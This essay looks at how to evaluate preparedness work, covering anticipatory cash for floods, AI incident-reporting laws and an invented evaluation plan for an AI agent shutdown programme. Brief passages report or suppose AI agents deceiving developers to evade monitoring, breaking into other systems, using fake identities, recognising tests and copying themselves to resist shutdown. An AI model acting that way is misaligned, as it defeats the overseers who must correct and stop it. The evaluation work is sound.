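Few institutions took the prospect of very powerful AI seriously in 2015, but some people in the effective altruism movement did, and they moved their careers or money towards AI safety. A journalist who criticised that shift at the time, and who now works for a funder of AI safety, wrote in 2026 that he had been badly wrong. AI had become enormously important, as the people who made the shift had expected, and some of them had founded research fields and organisations.

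Critics replied that forecasting AI progress correctly is different from making AI safer. They suggested that companies would have studied their models anyway, and that films had spread the idea of dangerous AI decades earlier. Supporters pointed to better-staffed government institutes, independent evaluators such as METR, and the many people who now work on the problem. They added that nobody could have prevented an AI catastrophe yet, because AI had not been powerful enough to cause one.

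The critics are right that accurate forecasts of AI progress don't show whether the forecasters' safety work helped, since they could have predicted the pace equally well if their work had been useless. The forecasts do help us judge whether the decision to do that work was sound. Working on AI safety in 2015 was a better bet than most people thought, even if a particular project achieved nothing.

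The institutes and evaluators are stronger evidence, because they have done things that a reviewer can check, such as finding the behaviour of Mythos 5. But governments might have created similar bodies once AI became powerful, even without the early advocates. To estimate the advocates' contribution, someone would need to learn from officials and their papers who persuaded them and how much sooner they acted as a result.

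Early concern about AI may also have increased the danger. Some participants in the dispute argued that it helped inspire the founders of leading AI companies and so brought forward the race to build powerful systems. If so, an evaluation that counted the movement's institutes and trained researchers but ignored the companies would overstate how much the movement reduced the risk.

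## Arranging the evaluation before the crisis

Most of the evaluators so far had to look for a comparison group after the crisis had started, but some aid agencies now set one up beforehand. They can do this because, under "anticipatory action", they decide in advance who will get help, where the money will come from and what forecast will release it. The World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations' food aid agency, counts 28 such operations between 2020 and 2024.

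### Cash before a flood in Bangladesh

On 4 July 2020, forecasts for Bangladesh's Jamuna River crossed a pre-agreed threshold, and WFP staff began phoning poor households on existing aid lists to check their details. A week later, a second threshold was crossed and a UN fund released the money. WFP sent 23,434 households enough cash for about two weeks' food, and more than half got it three days before the forecast peak. After a severe flood the year before, cash from the same fund had arrived 100 days after the peak.

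In *The Importance of Being Early?* (2026), Pople, Hill and colleagues could not randomise the payments, so they used households that had missed out for an administrative reason as a comparison group. WFP had time to hire only one of the country's 16 mobile-payment companies, bKash, and households without a working bKash account got nothing. The researchers surveyed 6,803 households selected for payment and 2,235 that had missed out, mostly in the same villages.

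Ten to twelve weeks later, children had eaten three meals the previous day in 80% of the unpaid households and about 84% of the paid ones. Average life satisfaction was 2.0 out of 10 without the cash and 2.4 with it. Paid households had taken about 9% more precautions, such as moving livestock, before the flood and lost slightly fewer assets. In a later survey, 29% of unpaid households recalled an adult going a whole day without food during the flood, and the rate was 62% lower among paid households.

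People who keep a payment account working may be better organised in other ways. The paid group was slightly better educated, and the researchers could not check whether it was also richer because nobody had surveyed the households before the flood. Because the study compares cash with no cash, it can't show that money before a flood does more good than the same money afterwards.

### The same cash, sooner or later

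Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Action for Floods*, directly tested the effect of payment timing with randomised trials in 138 villages in Nepal in 2022 and 300 in Bangladesh in 2024. Households in each country's trial all received the same sum, about $115 in Nepal and $41 in Bangladesh, but villages were randomly assigned to receive it early or late. Early payments began two days after the flood peak in Nepal and two days before it in Bangladesh. The other villages waited about six weeks in Nepal and one or two months in Bangladesh.

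The table combines the two countries. It compares early-paid households with those paid four to six weeks later.

| Early-paid households compared with later-paid ones | While the others were still waiting | After both had been paid |
|---|---|---|
| Food consumption score | 1.1 points higher (2.4%) | No clear difference |
| Use of harmful ways of coping, such as skipping meals | 1.1 points lower (6.8%) | No clear difference |
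| Anxiety and depression | 0.10 standard deviations lower | No clear difference |
| Life satisfaction | 0.18 standard deviations higher | No clear difference |

The middle column shows only that having the cash is better than still waiting for it. The last column, measured after both groups had been paid, tests the effect of timing. If early payment had just moved the benefit forward, the households paid later should have been ahead because their money was more recent, but they had only caught up.

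Equal scores could also mean that the early benefit had faded and the later payment had done little. The Bangladesh trial could test this, because a third of its villages had not yet been paid. Households paid early were still eating better than households in those villages, so the benefit had lasted about six weeks. By the final survey, after everyone had been paid, the differences had almost disappeared.

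Early payment therefore seems to give people several slightly better weeks at a very bad time, though the combined result for the food score narrowly misses the usual 5% significance level. According to The Xylom, GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, planned a much larger trial with over 100,000 families in northern Bangladesh for 2026.

### When the forecast or the payment fails

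WFP planned to pay the Nepalese households before the flood peaked. Dunsch, Adusumalli and colleagues (2025), in *Impact evaluation of Anticipatory Action in Nepal*, report that only half of the early group had the money within six days after the peak, and that some people had to walk a long way to collect it. The trial therefore tested fast relief, and provides little evidence about what people would do with cash before a flood.

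In north-east Nigeria, the comparison group's cash arrived in November 2022, about two months behind schedule, and the final survey took place in December, according to the International Rescue Committee's *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners*. The committee found that households paid before the flood had invested more in productive assets. But the comparison group had only a few weeks to spend its money before the survey, so some of that difference may have disappeared by spring.

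Forecasts can also point to the wrong place. In March 2023, as Cyclone Freddy approached Mozambique, GiveDirectly sent $225 each to 4,183 people in 11 villages. Severe flooding missed those villages but hit some nearby ones where the charity had enrolled nobody. Staff had seen that the storm would probably hit hardest much further north, but they had no way to pay people there. The money still went to poor families, most of whom had been through a serious flood in the previous year. But researchers evaluating only those villages would have learned nothing about preparing for a flood.

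### Publish the claim and measure the starting point

These studies suggest seven things to arrange in advance, and the order matters. Evaluators should first pre-register the evaluation by publishing the claim, the measures and the planned analysis before they know the results. They should also specify what would count against the claim. For example, they might agree that early payment has failed if it improves the food score by less than one point, or if households paid early later fall behind.

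The main choice is how much of the plan to fix in advance. A rigid plan may not suit the disaster that occurs, while a loose one lets researchers pick the most flattering result. In *Impact Evaluation of the Pilot Forecast-based Financing in Nepal*, Christian, Dunsch and Heirman (2022) dealt with this by specifying alternatives. They planned to compare three payment dates if rivers in both the east and the west triggered payments, and two if only one region did. They registered this plan after the flood but a day before the first survey, which was late but still early enough to be useful.

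Pre-registration works only if readers can see when researchers change the plan. Pople and colleagues planned to measure well-being by combining life satisfaction with hours of sleep, but dropped sleep after reading that one-off programmes rarely affect it. Life satisfaction alone shows a clear benefit, while the original combination shows only a marginal one. Their reason may be sound, and readers can judge it because the plan was public and the article reports both results. Keeping earlier versions of a study also helps readers spot changes. The same team's *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021) reported a 36% reduction in people going a day without food, compared with 62% in the later article.

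The next step is to measure how people are doing before the crisis. Evaluators can run a survey or use existing records. A survey lets them choose the right questions, but if a river floods badly one year in five, they will pay for about five annual surveys for each one they use. The Nepal team relied on WFP's registration data from that July. Random assignment made this acceptable, but the 2020 Bangladesh study needed a baseline much more. This step fails if the records are out of date, leave out the outcome that matters, or cover places the disaster misses.

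### Fix the trigger and draw lots

Evaluators then have to define the event that starts the evaluation. They get a result sooner if the event is common, but a rare event is a better test of preparation for a catastrophe. The Nepal scheme used a river level expected once every two years, and the 2020 Bangladesh scheme used one expected once every five. The chance of the river reaching that level at least once in three years is 88% for the Nepal scheme and 49% for the Bangladesh scheme.

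Preparing in several places also shortens the wait for a crisis to evaluate. Rivers in eastern and western Nepal tend not to flood together, and WFP was ready in both regions. If each region independently has a 50% chance of triggering in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 75%. In October 2022, only the western region triggered.

A drought can also be the trigger. In Niger, a satellite measure of whether crops are getting enough water releases drought payments when it falls 10% below its long-term median, according to the World Bank's *Tackling food insecurity with satellites and cash*. The measure reached that threshold in November 2021, but payments began only the following March.

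A trigger fails if people can argue about whether it has been met. The Nepal registration required a forecast probability of 50%, but Christian and colleagues' later paper gives 70%. The forecast that released the money was 73%, so the discrepancy made no difference, but a forecast of 60% could have started a dispute. A forecast trigger also misses disasters that nobody forecast. The evaluation should start after those too, or it will cover only the occasions when the warning system worked.

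Next, someone has to decide who gets the programme first, if possible by drawing lots among households or whole villages. Drawing among households gives more precise results, but paid families may share the money with unpaid neighbours (a spillover). In Nepal, evaluators drew lots among 140 villages after the trigger, so the draw included only places with a flood forecast. Where lots are impossible, the next best choice is a cut-off score, as with the preparedness grants discussed earlier.

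Drawing lots fails when people don't get what the draw assigned them. A similar problem arose in the 2020 study, which did not draw lots, where 12% of the supposedly unpaid households said WFP had paid them and 8% of those selected for payment did not report getting it. Pople and colleagues compared households by what WFP had intended to send. That probably understates the effect of the cash, but it is safer than moving households between groups afterwards. Drop-outs can do more damage. Security problems removed two villages from the Nepal trial, both from the early-paid group, and losing 20 that way could have ruined the comparison.

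### Secure the data, the evaluators and the forecasts

An evaluator needs a written agreement on data before anyone has a reason to refuse. The choice is between detailed records, which allow better analysis, and anonymous summaries, which protect people's privacy. In Bangladesh, the aid agency's privacy rules prevented Pople and colleagues from matching households that received early cash with those that received a separate payment after the flood, so they could not study the two together. A trusted third party could have matched the records and removed the names. For the Nepal trial, the World Bank has published documentation covering all three rounds of interviews.

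Evaluators can come from inside or outside the organisation. Insiders understand the programme and can get its managers to change a payment date, but outsiders have less to lose from a bad result. WFP's own evaluation office ran the Nepal study with researchers from the World Bank and the University of Chicago, and the team did report that the benefits faded. The arrangement was less independent than it could have been, but an outside team might not have persuaded WFP to choose by lot whose payments to delay.

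The evaluation budget has to last through years without a crisis. In 2025 the American government closed the US Agency for International Development, which had paid for the Nepal evaluation. A team still waiting for a flood at that point could have lost its funding, so it is better to set the money aside at the start.

Finally, evaluators should keep dated forecasts of the losses expected with and without the programme. They can make one forecast for the average disaster or several for disasters of different sizes. Several are better, as this invented example shows:

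| Size of flood | Households going hungry without early cash | With early cash |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 2 years | 10% | 7% |
| Once in 5 years | 30% | 18% |
| Once in 20 years | 60% | 45% |

If a once-in-five-years flood comes and 20% of paid households go hungry, the forecast suggests that the cash kept 10% of households from going hungry. Someone who had forecast only the worst flood would compare 20% with 60% and credit the cash with four times the benefit. A comparison group that received no cash, if there is one, shows whether the "without" column was right. An outsider should write the forecasts and update them whenever the programme changes, because the programme's managers could make any result look good by setting the "without" figure too high.

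### Who has to wait, and what it costs

Withholding help is unacceptable when evaluators already have good reason to think it saves lives and there is enough for everyone. With a staggered start, every group gets the programme and only the order is random. In Nepal, people could refuse to answer the survey without affecting their payment, and more than 9,000 households in villages outside the trial also got early cash.

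Waiting still does harm. In Nepal, the share of households with an acceptable diet was 8.3 percentage points higher in the early group while the later group waited. The delay therefore left about 120 of the 1,484 waiting households without an acceptable diet. In the trial's defence, ordinary relief often takes two or three months, so these households got their money sooner than they normally would have, and nobody had good evidence that paying even earlier would help. The second argument is weaker now that the trials have found a benefit. A staggered start also can no longer be used to assess the programme as a whole once everyone has joined.

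When delaying help is too dangerous, evaluators can give it to everyone immediately and compare two versions. Dunsch and colleagues suggest varying the size of the payment or adding other kinds of support. This shows which version works better, but not whether either is better than no help.

Being ready for a crisis costs more than responding to one, because nobody knows where it will strike. In Nigeria in 2024, for example, GiveDirectly enrolled 38,000 people but sent early cash to only 3,250 of them. Evaluators can save money by using the agency's lists and phone numbers and paying for surveys only after the trigger.

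### What AI laws will record

Three American states have passed laws that will produce dated records about advanced AI systems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and a person is hurt or killed.
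- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

Only the last covers near misses, and it covers only some of them. Most of the 2026 incidents described earlier would probably not qualify. Nobody was hurt when Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The agent that used fake identities during the AI Security Institute's test was deceiving an outside code reviewer, not its developer.

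A California report has to give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. It does not have to name the safeguards that worked. The deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring may report late or never. Anthropic did not find an incident from January until August.

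New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows only 72 hours for a report. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so it probably has much the same gaps. A report written within three days will contain less hindsight than one written after two weeks, but also more mistakes about the cause. Ideally, evaluators would have both the original report and a later correction.

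Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Auditors could examine near misses and successful safeguards, but they would not do so if they checked only whether a company followed its own safety rules. That check would show whether people used the safeguards, but not whether the safeguards reduced harm.

Records of failures alone can make a good safeguard look bad. Suppose one monitoring system misses 10 dangerous actions out of 10,000, and another misses 2 out of 20. Incident reports would show five times as many failures for the first, although its miss rate is 100 times lower. To calculate miss rates, an evaluator needs to know how many dangerous actions each system faced, including those it stopped. Nuclear regulators can score near misses partly because plants must report many faults that hurt nobody.

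California's law does produce some useful evidence from before an incident. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are dated statements of what a company believed and planned, which an evaluator can compare with what happened. However, the summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised totals of incidents. An outside evaluator will need a separate agreement with the company to see the summaries and reports. The company will also have to log the actions its safeguards block, which California's incident reporting rules don't require.

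## A worked evaluation plan for an AI safety programme

The new AI laws won't produce enough evidence to judge most safety programmes, so the people who run a programme have to collect their own. The programme in this example and its results are invented. A charity has written and tested a plan for shutting down a faulty AI agent and recovering from the damage. It offers the plan to 40 organisations that use agents for jobs such as paying invoices, and all of them accept. The charity can train only 20 organisations a year, so it draws lots to decide which get the plan now and which wait.

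Many organisations could use such a plan. In February 2026 ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security staff, polled 681 professionals in Europe. 59% didn't know how long their employer would take to stop an AI system in a security emergency, and only 21% said half an hour or less. In ISACA's worldwide poll, only 12% said their organisation regularly tested its shutdown or override procedures (Norton, 2026, *The AI incident response plan most organisations still don’t have*).

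A Scottish trial of drills for childbirth emergencies used a similar design. According to its published protocol, *THISTLE*, the researchers offered the training to all 12 maternity units and randomly chose four to start first, with the other two groups of four following at six-month intervals.

### What the charity publishes first

HM Treasury recommends that an evaluation plan set out the theory of change, how evaluators will measure outcomes and detect unintended ones, and who will collect the data. The charity's evaluation plan opens with its claim: "In the 12 months after the draw, organisations with the plan will have half as many serious incidents as organisations still waiting for it."

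The charity takes its definition of an incident from In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), which includes unexpected behaviour by an AI system even if the harm is only potential. An incident is serious if staff take more than an hour to contain it, and it is contained once the agent can no longer act and nothing it started is still running. The charity counts serious incidents because its plan can help staff stop an agent sooner but can't prevent it from going wrong.

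| Link in the causal chain | Measure | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations adopt the plan | An outsider checks in month 3 that someone has the authority to shut down each agent | Fewer than 15 of the 20 pass |
| Staff can carry it out | Time taken to contain an agent in a surprise drill in month 9 | Prepared organisations do no better than waiting ones |
| Staff use it in real incidents | Automatic logs of what staff did and when | Staff ignore the plan in more than half of incidents |
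| Fewer incidents become serious | Number of serious incidents in each group | The prepared group has at least as many |
| Losses fall | Cost of incidents, plus the cost of needless shutdowns | The prepared group's total is no lower |

The last row includes needless shutdowns because staff with a shutdown plan will probably use it more often, sometimes for a false alarm. A Dutch trial of childbirth drills, TOSTI, shows why the charity should decide in advance how to count these shutdowns. Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues (2025), in *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)*, report that trained teams gave more large blood transfusions and did more major procedures for heavy bleeding. The Dutch researchers said the training had encouraged these treatments, so they left severe bleeding out of the measure of harm they used to judge cost-effectiveness. They may have been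 right, but readers can trust such a choice more if researchers make it before they see the results.

### Too few incidents

The charity assumes that each organisation without the plan has 0.5 serious incidents a year. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 65% of organisations using AI agents reported at least one agent-related incident in the past year. If incidents happen independently and at the same rate everywhere, that is about one per organisation. If staff contain half of them within an hour, the remaining 0.5 a year are serious. A company that sells security for AI agents commissioned the survey, so the true rate may be lower.

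On this assumption, the 20 waiting organisations should have about 10 serious incidents in the year, and the 20 prepared ones should have about 5 if the plan halves the rate. Counts this small depend heavily on luck, so even if the plan works exactly as claimed, there is a 12% chance that the prepared group will have at least as many serious incidents as the waiting group. The charity should publish that figure alongside its fourth failure condition, because it is the chance that the condition will wrongly count against a plan that works.

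We can estimate how often a standard test would detect the difference by comparing the square roots of the two counts. If the number of incidents follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, its standard deviation is √λ. A small change in a number near λ changes its square root by about 1/(2√λ) times as much. The square root therefore has a standard deviation of about √λ × 1/(2√λ) = 1/2, and a variance of about 1/4, whatever the mean. *Causal Inference for Latent Outcomes Learned with Factor Models* (2025) describes this approximation as valid for means of about 5 or more, so the smaller group is only just large enough.

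The variance of the difference between the two square roots is 1/4 + 1/4. Measured in standard deviations, the expected difference is

$$\frac{\sqrt{10}-\sqrt{5}}{\sqrt{1/4+1/4}}\approx 1.31$$

A test at the 5% level requires a difference of at least 1.96. The observed difference varies around 1.31 with a standard deviation of 1, so it reaches 1.96 only about a quarter of the time. A one-year trial of a plan that halves serious incidents will therefore most likely show no statistically significant effect.

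For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the expected difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which takes about 46 serious incidents in one group and 23 in the other. With 20 organisations in each group, that would take more than four and a half years, and the second group would have to wait that long. The charity could finish in one year if it recruited about 92 organisations for each group.

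These figures assume that incidents are independent, but many organisations use agents built on the same few models, so one bad update could cause incidents at ten of them on the same day. If this clustering doubles the variance of the counts, the trial needs twice as many incidents. But an update that hit every organisation at once would also let the evaluator compare how prepared and waiting organisations handled the same fault. WannaCry could have allowed a similar comparison between patched and unpatched hospitals.

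### Drills, near misses and forecasts

Evaluators of public health preparedness have the same difficulty. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* points out that the United States has spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002, but large emergencies are too rare for statistical tests to be of much use. Evaluators can instead run drills as often as participants will tolerate.

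In month 9, an outside team starts a harmless test agent at each of the 40 organisations. The agent begins sending payments to a dummy account, and only one manager knows that it is a drill. The waiting organisations get no earlier drill, because practice would prepare them too. The team records the screens, and scorers who don't know each organisation's group rate the recordings. The team keeps the recordings so that others can score them again by another method, because, according to *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, researchers don't know which ways of assessing exercises work best.

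Giving staff a written test instead would probably measure the wrong thing, though it could save the charity money. Papageorgiou and colleagues describe a study in which 19 teams of six treated a simulated seizure in pregnancy. Members' scores on a knowledge test had no clear connection with how quickly their team gave the right drug.

Minor faults provide more data. Suppose each organisation has six a year, giving each group 120. If 30% of those in the waiting group last longer than 15 minutes and the plan cuts this to 15%, a test would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or somewhat less because faults at the same organisation tend to be alike. The agents' software should log faults automatically in both groups, because if staff reported them, the trained staff might report more and make the plan look harmful. Shorter minor faults are still only indirect evidence that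 the plan prevents serious ones.

Before the draw, outside experts also estimate what an incident would cost each organisation if staff contained it within an hour and if they did not. At that point, nobody knows which organisations will get the plan or have an incident, so the experts have no reason to exaggerate the losses the plan prevents.

### How much credit one success earns

In the month 9 drill, 16 of the 20 prepared organisations contain the agent within an hour, compared with 10 of the 20 waiting ones. Two months later, an agent at a prepared company starts paying suppliers twice. Staff contain it within an hour and the company loses $4 million. The experts had estimated that a longer incident of this kind would probably cost it $40 million.

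The plan deserves credit for only part of the $36 million, because half of the unprepared organisations also contained the drill. By the formula explained earlier, the probability of necessity is between (0.8 − 0.5)/0.8, or 37.5%, and (1 − 0.5)/0.8, or 62.5%. This means that between 6 and 10 of the 16 successful organisations owed their success to the plan. The plan's expected credit for the real incident is therefore between $13.5 million and $22.5 million.

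This estimate depends on three assumptions. The company has to be typical of the 20, since one with an unusually good security team would probably have managed without the plan. The waiting organisations must not have copied the plan from prepared ones, or the comparison will understate its effect. The $40 million figure has to be about right for the incident the company would have had without the plan. If its staff would have contained the agent after two hours, the loss might have been much smaller.

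The credit given to earlier preparation depends most on organisations doing about as well in real incidents as in drills. The table shows how much the credit changes if they don't.

| | Prepared organisations that contain it | Unprepared organisations that contain it | Probability of necessity | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real incidents are like the drill | 80% | 50% | 37.5–62.5% | $13.5m–$22.5m |
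| Real incidents are easier, because everyone drops other work to help | 90% | 80% | 11–22% | $4m–$8m |
| Real incidents are harder, because several agents fail together | 40% | 10% | 75–100% | $27m–$36m |

Sampling error is also large. If the plan made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as 16 to 10, in either direction, about one time in ten. With 20 organisations in each group, the 95% interval for the lower bound on the probability of necessity runs from 0 to about 62%, and the interval for the upper bound runs from about 38% to 100%. The drill results are therefore compatible with crediting the plan with none of the $36 million or all of it. With 200 organisations in each group and the same success rates, the intervals would narrow to 27–46% and 54–73%.

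*General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies a related quantity, the share of all cases in which a treatment makes the difference between success and failure. In the worst case, estimating its bounds to within five percentage points takes about 1,900 experimental cases and as many observational ones. In the paper's simulations, estimates from 120 cases were very noisy, though about 500 often gave good results. The charity should publish the $13.5–22.5 million estimate with its sampling error and not present it as a measured saving.

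### Do drills resemble real incidents?

Childbirth drills provide some of the best evidence on whether preparation helps, because births are common and hospitals record the outcomes. In one study that Papageorgiou and colleagues cite, training raised the success rate in simulated deliveries of a baby whose shoulder was stuck from 43% to 83%. In another British study, the share of newborns who scored poorly on a standard check of their condition five minutes after birth fell from 0.86% before training to 0.44% afterwards. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that other improvements in care caused the drop.

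The Scottish trial, which covered 87,204 births, was a much stronger test, and its results were disappointing. The odds of a poor score, adjusted for changes over time, were 21% lower once a unit's assigned start date had passed, but the 95% interval ran from 37% lower to 1% higher. Some units started early or late, and two never ran the training. When the researchers used the dates on which units actually started, the apparent benefit vanished. If the training had caused the 21% reduction, we would expect to see it at least as clearly with the actual dates, so the reduction may have been due to chance.

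Papageorgiou and colleagues, whose own hospital uses this training, attribute the result mainly to units that left out parts of the course or trained too few staff. That is plausible, and it suggests the charity should check how thoroughly each organisation has adopted its plan. But a wider review of 11 trials of emergency training in hospitals also found, on weak evidence, that such training may make little or no difference to survival. Training can therefore greatly improve performance in drills without clearly improving patients' outcomes.

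Staff can also forget what they learn in drills. Modelling based on the Dutch trial suggests that the benefit declines after about three months without refresher sessions. The charity waits until month 9 to hold its drill because a drill the week after training would make its plan look better than it will be for most of the year.

Manchester's emergency services held two hospital exercises in March 2017, two months before a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 86 health workers, almost all of whom had responded to the bombing. Those who had attended an exercise felt better prepared by their training, but did not rate their own performance clearly higher than the other respondents rated theirs. Skryabina and colleagues call their findings "strong objective evidence"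 that exercises improved the response. That claim is too strong, because the survey measured people's opinions of their own work.

Their interviews are more persuasive about particular decisions. One person said they had made different choices that night because an exercise had taught them to leave space in the operating theatres for patients with head injuries. Some people who had missed the exercises relied on colleagues who had attended, which could help explain why the two groups rated their performance about the same.

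Problems in a 2016 emergency exercise in Manchester recurred in a real bombing a year later. The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry* reports that firefighters arrived 90 minutes late to the simulated bombing and took more than two hours to reach the real one. The police duty officer was overwhelmed in the exercise, and the inquiry's chair found that the officer in that role on the night of the bombing had too much to do (Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*). This suggests that drills can reveal weaknesses that will matter in a real emergency, but inquiries are more likely to notice an exercise if the failure it predicted later happened.

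The charity can test the assumption that drill results predict performance in real incidents. After each real incident, it compares the time staff took with their time in the drill. If organisations that did well in the drill do no better than others in real incidents, the charity should stop using drill results to calculate credit.

### A safeguard that only one developer uses

Suppose a developer builds a monitor that reads its agents' planned actions and blocks dangerous ones. No other company uses the monitor, so the developer has no comparison group of organisations, but it can compare individual actions. It logs every action the monitor blocks, then has an outside team replay each one in a sealed copy of the system with the monitor off and every other safeguard on.

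Suppose the monitor blocks 200 actions in a year. In the replays, 150 are harmless, another safeguard stops 38, and 12 do damage. On this evidence, the monitor prevented 12 harmful actions. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the actions that the monitor allowed, to estimate how many dangerous ones it missed.

For low-risk tasks, the developer can choose at random whether the monitor blocks an action immediately or only alerts a person. This could produce thousands of comparisons, but they would all involve the same few models. If one flaw makes every copy of a model misbehave in the same way, thousands of tasks may provide little more evidence about that flaw than one would.

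The evaluation can't fully establish what would have happened without the monitor. An agent may behave differently in the sealed copy because it recognises a test. The company might also have released a more cautious product without the monitor, in which case the monitor prevented some harm but also encouraged the company to take the risk. The company should therefore record, for each release, whether it would have gone ahead without the monitor. People might not answer honestly, but an answer given before an incident is more reliable than one given afterwards.

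### A research grant whose results anyone can use

Now suppose a funder pays researchers to develop a better way of detecting faulty agents, and the researchers publish it for anyone to use. The funder wants the method to spread as widely as possible, so it can't withhold it from a comparison group of organisations. Like many research grants, this one probably just makes the discovery happen sooner.

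Before the work starts, the funder can ask outside researchers when they expect someone else to develop a similar method. Suppose 30 organisations adopt the method as soon as it appears, and it prevents 0.25 serious incidents a year at each.

| How much sooner the method appears because of the grant | Serious incidents prevented |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.5 |
| 8 months | 5 |
| 20 months | 12.5 |

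If the outside researchers' estimates range from 4 to 20 months, the funder should publish the whole range. It should also keep the scores of rejected applications. If a rejected team develops the same method six months later with other funding, that is good evidence that the grant saved little time. The funder can also ask organisations that adopt the method to record why they chose it and what they used before.

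Treasury guidance on funds that support many innovative projects recommends using the same measures for all of them as far as possible. It also says an estimate of each project's net impact is usually desirable. For safety research, common measures could include how many organisations use a method and how well it performs in an independent test. Failed projects should stay in the record, or the fund's costs will look too low.

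Even with good records, nobody will know exactly when the method would have appeared without the grant. Organisations can use a published idea without telling anyone, and a negative result can save other researchers years of work without anyone recording it. The method might also help developers build more capable agents, and some of the resulting benefit or harm would never appear in the funder's accounts.

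### Advocacy for a law

The charity might instead campaign for a law that requires organisations to have a tested shutdown plan. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011 that the usual methods of evaluation are almost useless for advocacy. They compared the American campaigns for health care reform and for a law to limit carbon emissions, which were both large, well funded and similar in strategy. By 2010 the health care campaign had produced a law and the emissions campaign had not reached a vote on the Senate floor, but the difference may have been mainly luck.

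Teles and Schmitt also distrust interim goals, such as a set number of co-sponsors for a bill. A small early victory can convince politicians that they have dealt with a problem, or alert opponents. They recommend that funders judge a whole portfolio of campaigns over many years, and focus on whether an organisation can adapt to events. This approach seems sensible, but it relies on the judgement of people who know the advocates well, and a funder could use it to excuse almost any failure.

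Written predictions would make that judgement easier to check. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* describes a framework that rates a campaign on nine conditions, including whether it has effective champions and good timing. A funder could record those ratings at the start and later check whether highly rated campaigns succeeded more often.

Forecasters could also estimate a bill's chances. Suppose they give it a 20% chance of passing without the campaign and 30% with it, and the law would prevent $500 million of harm. The campaign's expected value is then $50 million, whether or not the bill passes. If the bill passes, the probability that it would have failed without the campaign is at least 33%. It would be exactly 33% if campaigns never backfired, but Teles and Schmitt give good reasons to think they sometimes do, so the probability could be as high as 100% on these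 figures.

The charity should also keep its draft wording and the dates of its meetings, and find out which other groups are working on the same bill. If an unusual phrase from its draft appears in the law, that is strong evidence that the charity influenced the wording, though legislators might have passed an equally good law in other words. The forecasters' 30% can be checked for accuracy alongside their forecasts for other bills with campaigns behind them, but nobody can check the 20% in the same way, so the campaign's share of the credit will remain a judgement.

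### If nobody is left to evaluate

Some AI safety work aims to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone or destroy the institutions that could investigate it, so the work can only be evaluated before the catastrophe or in a world where it never happens. Ten years without a disaster are weak evidence about any rare disaster, and here they may be weaker still, because nobody would have been left to observe the catastrophe if it had happened.

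Experience with smaller incidents helps only if the same safeguards would work in a larger one. An organisation that can shut down an agent that pays invoices twice may be unable to stop one that copies itself to other computers and hides. The charity would need a separate claim about agents that resist shutdown, and separate drills in a sealed environment. Passing those drills would show that the plan can work against the kinds of resistance the testers thought of.

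The charity should report its estimate of catastrophe prevention separately from the savings it can measure. If it guesses that the plan reduces the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by one in a million, the expected benefit is $100 million. That is several times the credit for the real incident, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the charity added the two, most of the total would come from the guess, obscuring the better evidence. Keeping copies of the forecasts and logs in several countries, including some offline, would help after a disaster that some people survive.

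### When the measure becomes the goal

Publishing the measures in advance gives people a reason to improve their scores without reducing the danger. If the charity's funder pays a bonus for every organisation that passes the drill, staff will practise stopping an agent that sends payments to a dummy account. In the second year, 19 of the 20 organisations might pass. The charity should then test them on a fault they have never seen, such as an agent that deletes records. If only 11 pass that drill, most of the improvement is probably limited to the fault they practised. Anthropic's researchers saw something similar when they trained models on dilemmas like those in their test.

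Staff may stop reporting faults if managers reward low numbers of near misses, or report trivial faults if managers reward high numbers. Automatic logs reduce this problem, but people can still change what the software counts as a fault. The charity should therefore use the logs to learn about its plan, not to decide bonuses.

Measurement also takes time from other work. At Southmead Hospital in Bristol, staff time away from usual duties made up about 89% of the annual cost of childbirth drills, according to Papageorgiou and colleagues. The charity should limit the hours each organisation spends on the evaluation and ask staff what they postponed to prepare for a drill. If a security team puts off removing an agent's unnecessary access to bank accounts so that it can practise shutting the agent down, the organisation may score better even though it is in more danger.
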